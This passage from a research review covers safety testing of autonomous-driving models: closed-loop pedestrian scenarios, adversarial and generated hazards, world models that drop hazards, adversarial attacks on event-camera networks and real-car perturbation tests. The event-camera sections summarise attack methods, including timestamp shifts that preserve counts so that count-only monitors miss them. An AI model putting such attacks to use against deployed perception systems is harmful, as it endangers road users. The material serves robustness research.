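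| Model | Training | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely | Progress in the control scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% | 0.948 |
| | Open-loop | 74.9% | 22.7% | 0.978 |
| | Closed-loop | 12.3% | 78.5% | 0.915 |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% | 0.747 |
| | Open-loop | 9.8% | 42.9% | 0.788 |
| | Closed-loop | 4.9% | 85.9% | 0.954 |
| LAW | Original | 0% | 0% | 0.041 |
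| | Open-loop | 0% | 22.7% | 0.985 |
| | Closed-loop | 1.8% | 42.3% | 0.962 |

The original LAW hit nobody because it hardly moved, as its lack of progress in the control scene shows. AutoVLA hit the pedestrian twice as often after open-loop training, although its collision-free rate on fixed test frames had risen from 26% to 58%. Closed-loop training reduced how often it hit the pedestrian to below the rate before open-loop training.

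Control scenes matter for training too. When Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive without them, its collision-free rate on fixed frames rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But its progress in the control scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.224, because the model had learned to brake whether or not there was a pedestrian.

Even with control scenes, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive learned mainly to slow down before reaching the vehicle that hid the pedestrian. AutoVLA did this in 58% of cases, up from 10%. After the pedestrian appeared, it braked harder in only 12% of cases, up from 9%. Slowing early makes a collision less likely, but this may not help when someone steps out where nothing blocks the view.

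### Changing only the timing

Few studies isolate the effect of timing. One experiment by Luo and colleagues comes close, because it changed only the times to collision in the training scenes. They divided the range from 1.10 to 2.00 s into four intervals and measured how often ReCogDrive failed in each. The next round of training included more scenes from the intervals with more failures.

After the same number of training steps, the collision-free rate on fixed frames was 75.1% with this method and 69.1% when each interval got the same number of scenes. Allocating scenes only once, based on the first round's failures, gave 72.3%. The test had only 200 scenarios, so the gap between 72.3% and 75.1% may be noise. The 6-point gap between this method and equal allocation suggests that a model learns more from events timed to match its weaknesses than from events spread evenly across intervals.

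### The same hazard on a test track

The researchers then tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, where it controlled only the speed and a dummy played the pedestrian. In five trials each, the original model passed once without the safety driver having to brake, the open-loop version four times and the closed-loop version twice. In simulation, the closed-loop version had done better than the open-loop one. With so few trials, however, a gap at least as large as the one between the original and open-loop versions would arise by chance about one time in five even if the two were equally good.

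The speeds are more informative. When the dummy appeared, the original model was typically driving at 3.98 m/s and was 1.9 s from the crossing point. That is about 7.6 m away, and a car with the reaction time and braking from the example above needs 3.3 m to stop. The event was avoidable, but the model slowed by only 0.96 m/s. The open-loop version was already driving more slowly, at 2.87 m/s, and was 3.6 s from the crossing point. Neither model came to a full stop.

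### Searching for paths that cause a collision

A script covers only the hazards its writer thought of. Adversarial scenario generation instead searches for movements of other road users that make the tested car fail. If q is the other vehicle's path and Q is the set of allowed paths, a simple version of the problem is

minimise over q in Q: the smallest distance between the two vehicles at any time

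The tested car may brake or swerve in response to q, so its path also depends on q. In many methods, a second learned model controls the other vehicle and receives a reward for causing a collision. Li and colleagues call adversarial methods the most common approach. The alternatives they describe learn rare accidents from recorded data or construct them from traffic rules and accident statistics.

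*Adv-BMT* (2025) avoids much of the search by starting from the crash:

1. Take a recorded drive and sample a collision as its last frame, with a new vehicle touching the recorded car.
2. Predict the new vehicle's movement backwards in time from that frame.
3. Discard paths that break rules for realistic and feasible driving.

The collision happens if the tested car drives exactly as in the recording, but the car may avoid it by braking or swerving. The method therefore produces collisions efficiently, but the events leading up to some of them may be implausible. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) found that starting from random collisions can lead to unrealistic paths, and proposed choosing the collision frame based on its probability.

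*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports a closed-loop test with adversarial vehicles. UniAD and VAD both scored above 0.8 on the two main measures in ordinary traffic, but performed markedly worse when the adversarial vehicles were added. At one junction, UniAD planned to move away from the other vehicle but still hit it, while VAD did not try to avoid it. Both models had passed the same junction without the adversarial vehicle, so poor image quality does not explain the collisions.

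The comparison shows that the added vehicles caused the failures, but a better driver might have failed too. An optimiser rewarded for every collision tends to select the pedestrian at 5 m rather than the one at 14 m. To prevent this, the allowed set Q should contain only paths that a reference driver can survive. The search then finds failures that a better planner could have avoided.

### Editing camera images

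Models that drive from camera images need to see the hazard. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, insert pedestrians into reconstructed streets as follows:

1. Find a pedestrian who could reach a vehicle's future path at a possible speed.
2. Choose when they meet, favouring moments that require little change in the pedestrian's movement:

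cost = turning angle / 180° + |required speed − current speed| / maximum speed

3. Choose the gap at that moment. Zero is a grazing contact, and a negative value means a deeper collision.
4. Generate the pedestrian's path with a learned model, correcting its direction every 0.4 s, and discard candidates that break limits such as the maximum speed.
5. Generate body movements that follow the path, place the pedestrian in the 3D scene and render the camera images.

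With a maximum speed of 5 m/s, a 45-degree turn would count as 0.25 and a speed increase from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s as 0.20, for a total of 0.45. So the tester controls timing and severity separately, which a text instruction to a video generator does not guarantee.

Seven end-to-end models, including UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive, averaged 88.8 out of 100 on the original scenes and 47.4 with the inserted pedestrians. But the test was open-loop, so the car did not slow down when a model planned to brake. The route also ended at the first labelled frame in which the planned path led to a collision within 0.5 s. A car travelling at 10 m/s is then less than 5 m from the collision, which is too close for any plan to stop it in time.

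This rule probably accounts for much of the drop. Average route completion fell by 36.6 points, while the score for avoiding collisions fell by only 12.9. Six quite different models also had nearly the same route completion, 61% to 64%, as one would expect if the recorded car's path largely determined where the route ended. A closed-loop run would show whether the models could have slowed down earlier.

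*CriticalScenes* (2026) reports closed-loop results for edited images. It uses NeuroNCAP, a test that inserts hazards into reconstructed real streets and renders new images as the car moves. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision. "Adapted" models were trained further on generated critical scenes.

| Model | Frontal | Stationary | Side | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
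| UniAD, adapted | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |

UniAD did better with stationary obstacles and SparseDrive with side and frontal conflicts, so a test with only one type of hazard could reverse their ranking. In open-loop tests on the generated scenes, further training cut the L2 error of UniAD's planned paths at three seconds from 16.77 to 1.99 m. In closed loop, however, its overall collision rate hardly changed, because fewer collisions with stationary obstacles were partly offset by more in side and frontal conflicts.

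### When generated video leaves out the hazard

NeuroNCAP and the edited scenes above represent the hazard as an explicit object in a 3D scene. A driving world model is a learned video simulator with no such object. Given a short video and the car's planned movement, it generates what the camera would see next. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether such models preserve a recorded hazard when the car drives differently than it did in the recording.

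Each of 186 CARLA cases had three runs. The first contained the hazard: a car emerging from a side street, a car cutting in or a lead vehicle braking. In the second, the hazard occurred again, but the tested car accelerated, slowed or stopped. In the third, the tested car moved as it had in the second, but the other vehicle never began its manoeuvre. The world models Vista and DrivingWorld were given the first 1.5 s of the second run and had to generate the following 1 s.

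To score a generated video, the researchers measured how much more similar it was to the second run than to the third:

recovered fraction = (Δ(generated) − Δ(no hazard)) / (Δ(correct) − Δ(no hazard))

Here Δ is a video's similarity to the correct run minus its similarity to the run without the hazard. A score of 0 means the video matches the run without the hazard, 1 means it matches the correct run, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both.

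| Hazard | Cases | Vista | DrivingWorld | Vista, with recorded pixels | DrivingWorld, with recorded pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from a side street | 60 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Car cuts in | 45 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Lead vehicle brakes | 81 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The videos looked fluent even when they left out the hazard. In one side-street case, neither model showed the emerging car. In one cut-in case, Vista removed the other car and DrivingWorld left it in its original lane.

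The cause is that the models received only the opening of the recording, which often gives no sign that a car will emerge. They generated a plausible continuation, which could be a street where nothing happens. To reproduce a particular event, they also need evidence of what happened next. Zhang and colleagues took pixels from the rest of the recording, shifted them to the new camera position and used the world model to fill in the gaps. The last two columns of the table show the improvement.

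They also checked whether the timing of this evidence mattered. In a simpler version of the method, Vista's average score was 0.66 with pixels from the correct moment. It was 0.40 with pixels from half a second earlier, almost the same as without any. With pixels from a different case with a similar event, the score was 0.62, so a high recovered fraction does not prove that the right car is in the right place. A separate measure of image differences detected the substitution.

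The study has limits. Vista and DrivingWorld were run on CARLA images, which differ from their training videos. The other vehicles followed scripts, whereas real drivers would have reacted to the tested car over periods longer than about a second. There were only ten pedestrian cases, too few to report.

Even so, the results suggest that any test relying on generated video can make a planner look safer than it is. Suppose a planner would collide in 40 of 100 hazardous scenes, but the generator leaves out the hazard in 30 of them. If the omissions are unrelated to the planner's weaknesses, the test records only about 28 collisions. In closed loop, the hazard could also disappear just as the car brakes, and the planner would get credit for avoiding a collision that was no longer possible. Testers therefore need to specify the other road user's path and check in every clip that the hazard appears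 at the right place and time.

Specifying the event in detail helps but does not solve the problem. *TrafficImag* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators could insert or remove a road user in footage from fixed roadside cameras, given the routes, timing and who should go first. A video passed only if the edit was correct, the road users followed the requested routes and passed in the right order, and unrelated traffic stayed unchanged. Human raters judged 60 videos from each generator without knowing which generator had made them.

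| Generator | Correct interaction, including order | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 71.7% | 55.0% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 61.7% | 43.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 51.7% | 35.0% |

Without the detailed specification, the best generator met all requirements in only 23.3% of its videos. Roadside footage differs from a car's view, but getting the order of events wrong would be just as serious in a driving test. If the tested car is supposed to yield to a crossing van but the video shows the van waiting, the correct response changes from yielding to driving on.

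### Training on generated incidents

Generated incidents can be useful for training even when they do not reproduce a particular recording, provided someone checks what they show. In *RISE*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) created a dataset for this purpose called CounterDrive. It starts from real frames in nuScenes and NAVSIM. A text prompt describes the scene, the incident, its location and the road user involved. The video generator Wan 2.7 then produces a ten-second clip, and another program estimates the car's movement from it.

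Human annotators check this movement, mark the first frame of the incident, and record whether the car or someone else caused it. They discard clips with severe distortion or unreliable motion. The final dataset has 7,445 training clips and 1,511 test clips.

RISE, the researchers' planner, predicts compact descriptions of future scenes before choosing a path. It uses the clips to train this prediction. It also learns to assign an incident clip the same risk as the real recording from the same starting frame until the incident begins, and a higher risk from then on. Keeping the risks equal before the incident discourages the planner from treating every generated image as dangerous. It learns which paths to drive only from real recordings.

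Adding CounterDrive to the basic planner raised its score on NAVSIM's second version from 88.9 to 89.8 out of 100. When the planner could also decide how far ahead to predict, the gain was smaller, from 90.4 to 90.8. These scores do not show whether the planner would avoid more inserted hazards in closed loop. Lu and colleagues did not test adding the same number of ordinary clips, so some of the gain may come from having more video.

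The effect on risk assessment was much larger. The probability that the model ranked a hazardous clip above a safe one was 0.49 to 0.52 without CounterDrive, no better than chance, and 0.93 to 0.96 with it, depending on how far ahead the model looked. But the test clips came from the same generation process as the training clips, and the model without CounterDrive had never learned to rank such clips. The model with CounterDrive may also have learned to recognise distortions that appear in generated video once an incident begins. Testing it on recordings of real near-misses would show how much of the improvement carries over to real driving.

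## Shifted and added events in event cameras

An ordinary camera records all its pixels together at fixed intervals. Each pixel in an event camera works independently and records only changes in its own brightness. Each recorded change is called a pixel event (unrelated to road events such as cut-ins). Since every pixel event has its own timestamp, a timing error can affect only a few pixels, whereas a delay in an image or scan affects all of it.

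### What each pixel reports

A pixel event consists of four values, (x, y, time, sign). The first two give the pixel's position, the time is precise to microseconds, and the sign is +1 if the pixel became brighter and −1 if it became darker. A pixel reports an event when

|log(brightness now) − log(brightness at its last event)| ≥ C

where C is a fixed threshold. With C = 0.2, a pixel reports each time its brightness rises by about 22%. If the edge of a white van passes over a pixel and triples its brightness, the pixel reports five positive events in quick succession. When nothing moves and the light is steady, the camera reports only noise.

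Event cameras suit driving because they hardly blur during fast movement and handle abrupt changes of light well. *Event-based Vision meets Deep Learning on Steering Prediction for Self-driving Cars* (Maqueda, Loquercio and colleagues, 2018) describes an event camera with a dynamic range of 140 decibels, compared with 55 for the ordinary images in its data. This means the brightest light the sensor can handle is ten million times as bright as the darkest, compared with about 560 times for the ordinary images.

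### Predicting the steering angle

*Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras* (2025) traces event-based end-to-end driving to DDD17, a 2017 dataset with about 12 hours of driving in Switzerland and Germany. The DDD17 camera produces grey images and pixel events from the same light sensors, so the two can be compared on the same view. Maqueda and colleagues used the dataset for the first large study. They counted the events at each pixel over 50 milliseconds, counting positive and negative events separately, and trained a network to predict the steering angle a third of a second ahead. The table gives the network's root-mean-square error in degrees for three kinds of input.

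| Conditions | Grey image | Difference of two grey images | Pixel events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.31 | 2.62 | 2.33 |
| Sunny day | 16.85 | 9.62 | 9.47 |
| Evening | 6.37 | 6.07 | 5.01 |
| Night | 5.88 | 4.73 | 3.82 |

Pixel events gave the lowest error every time. But on sunny days, subtracting one ordinary image from the next worked almost as well, so most of the gain in those conditions came from information about movement, which an ordinary camera can also supply. The event camera made more of a difference in the evening and at night.

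The error also depended on the length of the counting window. On sunny days it was 11.53 degrees with 10-millisecond windows, 9.47 with 50 and 15.87 with 200. A short window contains few events, while moving edges smear across the image in a long one.

The network never steered a car, and its test results provide little evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar roads, because the training and test data came from alternating 40-second and 20-second stretches of the same recordings.

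### Event cameras in driving research in 2026

Wallis (2026) writes in *Event Camera Technology* that driver-assistance systems still rely on ordinary cameras. She cites research in which an ordinary camera taking 20 images a second, paired with an event camera, reacted as fast as a camera taking 5,000. This shortens the wait for the next image from 50 to 0.2 milliseconds, but it doesn't help much if the planner then takes a second to compute.

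*Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception* (2026) introduces another event-camera dataset. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the work from detection to planning in *EventDrive*. They combined three existing sets of recordings into 471,543 samples and trained a vision-language model on questions about the scene, the movement of other road users and the car's own path. With pixel events alone, the model's planned path was on average 6.89 m from the recorded one. A similarly trained model with ordinary images alone was 4.54 m off, and a model with both was 3.66 m off.

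Lu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that event-only models excel at predicting speed and direction. For changes in other road users' speed, the event-only model was right in 34.7% of cases, the trained image-only model in 36.8% and the combined model in 42.4%. The image-only model apparently received single images, so giving it a short ordinary video might have brought some of the same improvement as adding events.

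### From a stream to network input

Most networks need input of a fixed shape, so software first has to convert the stream. There are three main ways to do this.

- **Counts per window:** the software counts the events at each pixel over a window, as in the steering study. The order of events within the window is lost.
- **Time bins:** the software divides the window into B equal bins and counts the events in each. An event at time t goes into bin number ⌊B · (t − start) / (end − start)⌋, starting from zero. The model in *EventDrive* uses 20, 50 and 100 bins side by side and learns which resolution suits the scene.
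- **Individual events:** the network receives the events as a list of points in space and time, so it keeps their exact times.

Suppose a pixel reports one event 3 ms after the start of a 10 ms window, and someone changes its timestamp.

| New time | Count over 10 ms | Counts in two 5 ms bins | Individual event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms (unchanged) | 1 | 1, 0 | 3 ms |
| 4 ms | 1 | 1, 0 | 4 ms |
| 9 ms | 1 | 0, 1 | 9 ms |
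| 12 ms | 0 | 0, 0 | 12 ms |

Moving the event to 9 ms changes the 5 ms grid but not the 10 ms count image. Moving it to 4 ms changes only the input of a network that processes individual events.

Changing the times of events can reverse the apparent direction of movement. If an edge passes five neighbouring pixels from left to right, they produce events at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 ms. Reversing these times makes the edge appear to move from right to left. The count image is the same in both cases, but the 5 ms grid shows the right-hand pixels first after the reversal.

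### Shifting and adding events

Four studies have used changes like these to make networks fail, but none used driving data. Their networks classify recordings of objects, handwritten digits, hand gestures or everyday actions, and an attack succeeds if it turns a correct classification into a wrong one.

*Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (Lee and Myung, 2022) was the first paper to attack the events themselves instead of the images computed from them. It used N-Caltech101, a set of object pictures recorded with a moving event camera. One method shifted the times of existing events in the direction that most increased the network's error. The other added new events where they would do the most harm and then adjusted their times. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

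| Time bins | Shifted events | Added events | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.5 | 14.7 | 95.9 |
| 5 | 96.1 | 24.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 96.0 | 61.5 | 99.0 |

The shifts could reach a tenth of the recording's length for the network with ten bins and a fifth for the others. Shifts also fooled the network with a single bin, because these networks fill each bin with values computed from the events' times instead of counting the events.

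Still, shifts designed for one network often failed on another. Shifts designed for the ten-bin network fooled the one-bin network in 0.7% of cases, while those designed for the one-bin network fooled the ten-bin network in 27.5%. Lee and Myung explain that small shifts disappear when a larger bin merges them. The shifts designed for the one-bin network could also be twice as large, which probably contributed to the difference.

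Training on altered recordings raised the five-bin network's accuracy on shifted events from 3% to 53% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered recordings from 85% to 81%. When the attack also added events, accuracy after this training reached only 23%.

### Moving a few events between bins

In *Time Is All It Takes* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed by moving far fewer events. They tested spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses instead of continuous values. The attack moves events between ten time bins without adding or deleting any, so each pixel's event count over the recording stays the same.

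On DVS Gesture, a set of recorded hand gestures, moving about 1.2% of the events fooled three networks in 68%, 87% and 91% of cases. Moving 2.5% fooled each network in at least 98% of cases. The paper's summary reports a success rate above 90% with fewer than 2% of events moved, but at the settings tested this holds for only one of the three networks.

The networks were more robust when their input grid counted the events in each bin than when it recorded only whether a bin contained any. With 4,000 events moved, one network failed on 67% of recordings when it received counts and on 99% when it received only presence or absence. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because moving one event can switch a presence value on or off, whereas a count changes more gradually.

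Training against the attack did not work for the presence grid. It reduced accuracy on unaltered gestures from 95% to between 23% and 48%, depending on the version of the attack used in training. After 4,000 moves, the retrained networks classified at most about 10% of gestures correctly.

### Changes that one representation cannot show

Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, turned the 3-to-9 ms example into an attack. They moved events only within fixed counting windows, so every count stayed the same. A network that receives only these counts must give the same output, and a monitor that checks only the counts cannot detect the change. A second network that divides each window into finer bins receives a different input.

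The table shows how often such changes fooled three types of network when the attack moved at most 10% of events. The second number in each cell is the rate for random moves within the same windows.

| Dataset | Spiking network (SEW-ResNet) | Transformer | Recurrent network (GRU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVS Gesture (gestures) | 34.1% / 0.8% | 51.0% / 1.1% | 98.7% / 2.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | 65.0% / 2.1% | 86.0% / 5.1% | 99.0% / 22.0% |
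| N-Caltech101 (objects) | 36.2% / 1.3% | 70.7% / 2.3% | 89.5% / 8.8% |
| DailyDVS-200 (actions) | 34.2% / 9.3% | 98.3% / 13.6% | 98.9% / 16.2% |

Moving events at random did much less harm, so the failures depend on which events move and where they go. The recurrent network was the most vulnerable on every dataset. A second search method found similarly harmful changes in another spiking network, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to the first method.

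A change that preserves every count can still move events far in time. On gestures, the attack fooled that other spiking network in 81% of cases, but in only 52% with an average shift of 200 milliseconds or less, so the windows must have been longer than 200 milliseconds. When events could move by only one fine bin, the success rate fell to 35% for this network and to 17% for SEW-ResNet, but stayed at 99% for the recurrent network. The transformer failed slightly more often under this limit, in 58% of cases rather than 51%, so the search without the limit probably missed some of the most harmful changes.

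The obvious defence is to count events over a second set of windows. If a monitor also counts from 5 to 15 ms, moving an event from 3 to 9 ms raises that count from 0 to 1. Dipu and colleagues measured how much this restricts an attacker. Keeping each window's count unchanged means keeping the total of its fine bins the same, which leaves seven out of eight possible directions of change free (87.5%). This falls to 75% if the attacker must also preserve the counts in a second, shifted set of windows, and to 62.5% with a third set. The attack's success rate against the other spiking network fell from 75% to 62% and then to 37%, but the recurrent network still failed almost every time.

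The researchers found these changes in the counts by comparing altered recordings with the originals. A car has no original to compare with, so a change in the counts does not mean it would detect the attack. In a separate controlled study that varied the window lengths at random, a detector given the lengths separated altered from normal data almost perfectly, while one without them did little better than chance.

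### Spreading a change over neighbouring events

Networks that process individual events avoid the information loss of counting, but they can also respond to much smaller changes. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, tested three such networks on gestures, objects and digits. Their attack changes an event's position and time but not its sign. It also spreads each change over nearby events:

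total change = own change + ½ · (weighted average of nearby events' changes + weighted average of later neighbours' changes)

Neighbouring events move in similar ways, and the altered stream keeps more of its local structure. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases for every network and dataset. The average time shift was between 0.01% and 1.4% of the recording's length.

An older method that did not spread the change reached a success rate of at least 99.7%, usually with somewhat larger changes, so spreading does not explain why the attack succeeded. It is unclear whether a real event stream could contain the altered data, because the attack treats pixel positions as continuous, whereas a camera reports whole pixels. Rounding the positions might undo some of the effect.

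Removing outliers, dropping events at random or cleaning the stream with another network reduced the attack's success rate against EventMamba, one of the three networks, to between 16% and 62%. The attack was apparently not adapted to these filters, so an attacker who knew about them might succeed more often.

### What carries over to driving

The 2018 steering network receives only event counts over 50-millisecond windows, so shifting events in time within a window cannot change its steering angle on any dataset. The *EventDrive* model uses finer bins, so some of the same shifts would change its input. Using only coarse counts could defend against these shifts, but it discards the order of events, which can show which way something is moving.

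The success rates against gesture classifiers do not show how well these attacks would work on a driving model. In a 50-millisecond window, an event can move by less than 50 milliseconds, far less than many of the shifts in the gesture test. Unlike a classifier's answer, a steering angle can be slightly wrong, and the next prediction can correct it. The attacks also did not have to fool a model that receives unaltered images from an ordinary camera as well.

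Ordinary timing faults are probably less harmful than these attacks, since randomly shifting events rarely fooled most of the networks. A constant clock error shifts all events together and preserves their order, but the events then no longer match the images from an ordinary camera.

All four attacks change the data after they leave the sensor, and most of them require detailed knowledge of the network. It may be easier to attack with a physical texture. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 study that designed such textures to fool event-based pedestrian detectors. The pixel events from such a texture are real and have correct timestamps, so checking the timestamps would not reveal the attack.

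## From prediction errors to the behaviour of the vehicle

Once a model controls the car, each steering error changes the next image it receives. The error then shrinks or grows depending on how the model responds to that image.

### How errors fade or grow

Suppose a perturbation makes a model steer b degrees too far left in every frame. The model also steers back by k degrees for each metre the car is from the centre of its path. The car drifts left until the two cancel out, and then stays at

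offset = b / k

With b = 1 and k = 3, the car settles 0.33 m left of centre. If the perturbation also makes the model respond less to the car's position, so that k falls to 0.75, the offset is 1.3 m, which may be enough to hit something. With k = 0, the car keeps drifting. At 20 km/h, a car with 2.8 m between its axles is 0.4 m off centre after two seconds and 1.5 m off after four.

Recordings mostly come from drivers who keep to the middle of their path, so an open-loop test can measure b but gives little information about k.

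Brief errors do much less harm than lasting ones. If the front wheels point 10 degrees the wrong way for one image at 30 images a second, the car turns by only 0.7 degrees, and the model can correct this using the next images. If the same error lasts a second, the car turns by 20 degrees and ends up about 1 m off its path.

In a modular system, if the detector loses a parked car for one scan, the planner may drop its path around the car and have to plan it again when the vehicle is closer. If this keeps happening, the planner switches between two paths and the vehicle may start to swerve too late. A tracker can prevent this by keeping the car's bounding box for a few scans after the last detection.

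### 72 perturbations in a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) measured how well errors on recordings predict failures on the road. They applied 41 camera perturbations and 31 LiDAR perturbations to two driving systems in a Volkswagen Passat.

One system is a neural network modelled on DAVE-2, an NVIDIA design from 2016. It computes a steering angle from a single camera image, without a map or memory. The researchers trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the test street.

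The other is Autoware Mini, a modular system that finds obstacles from geometry rather than with a trained detector. It removes the ground from the LiDAR scan, groups points that lie close together and draws a box around each group. A planner then steers around the boxes, using a map and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm.

The study had three stages:

1. **Recordings.** The researchers altered a 128-second drive with 3,840 images and 640 scans, and compared each system's output with its output on the original data.
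2. **The car's computer.** They replayed the recording on the car's hardware and timed each perturbation. To go on to the road test, a perturbation had to take less than 33 milliseconds per image or 200 milliseconds per scan.
3. **The road.** Software altered the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h. Each perturbation started at its highest severity, and the researchers tried a lower one only after a failure.

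The test street is a 450 m public road with three curves and no junctions or lane markings. Parked cars partly block the driving lane. Each road test of a perturbation covered only part of the street.

Shearing, scaling and rotating the LiDAR scan took up to 287 milliseconds. This exceeded the time limit, so the researchers never tested these geometric changes on the road.

### Measures and failure types

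On recordings, the main measure for the steering network is the mean squared difference between the steering angles with and without the perturbation. The main measure for the LiDAR system is retention, the share of the original boxes that it still finds in the altered scan. A second LiDAR measure is how far these boxes have moved.

On the road, a run could fail in five ways:

- **Erratic start:** the steering swings so strongly at the beginning that the test cannot start.
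- **Understeer:** the car turns too little in a curve and drifts outwards.
- **Oversteer:** the car turns too much and leaves its path.
- **Road departure:** the car leaves its lane on a straight section after small errors add up.
- **Collision:** the car touches an obstacle such as a parked car.

The researchers also measured the car's distance from its normal path and its steering jitter, which is the average change between successive steering commands. For the LiDAR system, they measured the share of vehicles within 5 m that it detected.

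### Covered, distorted and blurred images

The table shows camera perturbations that change geometry or visibility, blur the image, or add objects. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, converted to degrees of steering-wheel angle.

| Perturbation | Typical error on recordings | Highest severity passed (of 5) | Failures at higher severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion (small pixel shifts) | 6° | 5 | – |
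| Motion blur | 15° | 5 | – |
| Pixelation | 18° | 4 | Oversteer |
| Object overlays | 29° | 2 | Oversteer |
| Black patches | 44° | 3 | Erratic start |
| Lines drawn along edges | 46° | 5 | – |
| Cutout (black rectangles) | 73° | 2 | Understeer, erratic start |
| Blending parts of the image | 83° | 2 | Erratic start |

The two image changes that caused the largest errors on recordings also made the car fail early, but for those in the middle of the ranking, the size of the error did not reliably predict failure. Object overlays caused a smaller typical error than edge lines, yet the car failed with overlays at three severity levels and passed with edge lines at the highest level. The average error also does not show brief peaks, and the overlay changed the steering-wheel angle by as much as 235 degrees.

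Some failures developed gradually. In failed runs with cutout, the car averaged 0.91 m from its normal path before the final metres, compared with 0.75 m in the run it completed. With a filter that keeps only fine detail, however, the car drove no worse than usual until it collided 96% of the way along the route.

### Misaligned and thinned LiDAR scans

For LiDAR, the number of boxes that survived was a poor guide to what happened on the road:

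| Perturbation | Boxes kept, average | Largest average box shift | Low severity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field of view | 38% | 0.14 m | Passed | Collision | Collision |
| Random thinning | 74% | 0.44 m | Not run | Not run | Passed |
| Fewer laser beams | 75% | 0.52 m | Passed | Collision | Collision |
| Spatial misalignment | 84% | 0.51 m | Collision | Collision | Understeer |
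| Noise around moving objects | 88% | 0.60 m | Passed | Collision | Collision |
| Ghost points | 89% | 0.47 m | Not run | Passed | Collision |
| Cutout | 94% | 0.20 m | Not run | Not run | Passed |
| Global thinning | 97% | 0.07 m | Passed | Collision | Collision |
| Uniform noise on vehicles only | 97% | 0.06 m | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Motion smearing | 97% | 0.19 m | Not run | Not run | Passed |

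Spatial misalignment moves the whole scan relative to the vehicle. The system still finds most parked cars, so retention stays high, but it places them up to half a metre from their true positions. If the shift is the same in every scan, it acts like the constant bias b, and the planner steers around the wrong place every time. Random thinning removes some points without moving the rest, and a nearby parked car may still have enough points to form a group.

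This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because random thinning also moved the boxes by up to 0.44 m on average. The contrast is also less certain than it looks, because most combinations of perturbation and severity probably had a single run. The 119 reported road runs are about as many as there were combinations. Even if random thinning made the car fail half the time, a single run would have a 50% chance of showing no failure. Global thinning, a different way of removing points, kept 97% of the boxes and caused collisions at two severities.

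Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest flickering as a cause of the LiDAR failures, because they saw vehicles disappear from the detections and reappear moments later. Even so, in completed runs the system detected on average at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m.

An average detection rate cannot show whether flickering was a problem. At five scans a second, a rate of 97% could mean one missed scan every seven seconds, which is probably harmless, or five missed scans in a row about every half minute, with the car travelling 5.6 m during each gap. The researchers also calculated this rate only for completed runs, so it leaves out the failed ones. Deleting single boxes on purpose would test the flickering explanation directly.

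Delay may have contributed to some of the failures. Adding noise to vehicles took 115 milliseconds per scan on average and up to 172 milliseconds, in which time the car travels almost a metre. Delay alone was probably not enough to cause a failure, since the car passed with cutout, which took about as long. Delay cannot explain the failures with misalignment, which took only 3 milliseconds on average.

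### How well recordings predicted failures

Across the camera perturbations, the error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road. For LiDAR, the correlation with failure was 0.40 for lost boxes and 0.19 for shifted boxes. The correlation for shifted boxes is weak enough to be due to chance.

These correlations may be too low because the researchers tested a mild version of a perturbation only if a stronger one had caused a failure. This left out many mild versions that would have caused small errors and no failures, and including them would probably have raised the correlations.

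None of the five camera conditions with the largest errors on recordings were among the five that failed most often on the road. This is weak evidence if each condition had only one run, because every failure rate would then be either 0% or 100%, and more than 30 camera conditions would tie for the highest rate.

The location of the failures is more informative. Many different camera perturbations made the car fail around the same curve in the middle of the route. Some of the collisions happened just after the curve, when the car had begun to recover but drifted into parked cars. Most LiDAR failures were collisions near the start. An error that is harmless on a straight, empty stretch can cause a collision where the car has little room, and averaging errors over a whole recording hides this difference.

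### Training on perturbed images

The researchers then fine-tuned the steering network on its original images plus one perturbed copy of each, choosing the type and severity of the perturbation at random. They drove the original and fine-tuned versions along the whole street three times in each of five real conditions.

| Condition | Original, runs completed | Where the other runs ended | Fine-tuned, runs completed |
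|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% of the route | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43% to 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35% to 61% | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the fine-tuned network completed all 12 runs and the original completed only one. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with three runs per condition. Fine-tuning also helped slightly in normal conditions, where the average distance from the reference path fell from 1.18 to 1.02 m. Average jitter fell in every condition except mud.

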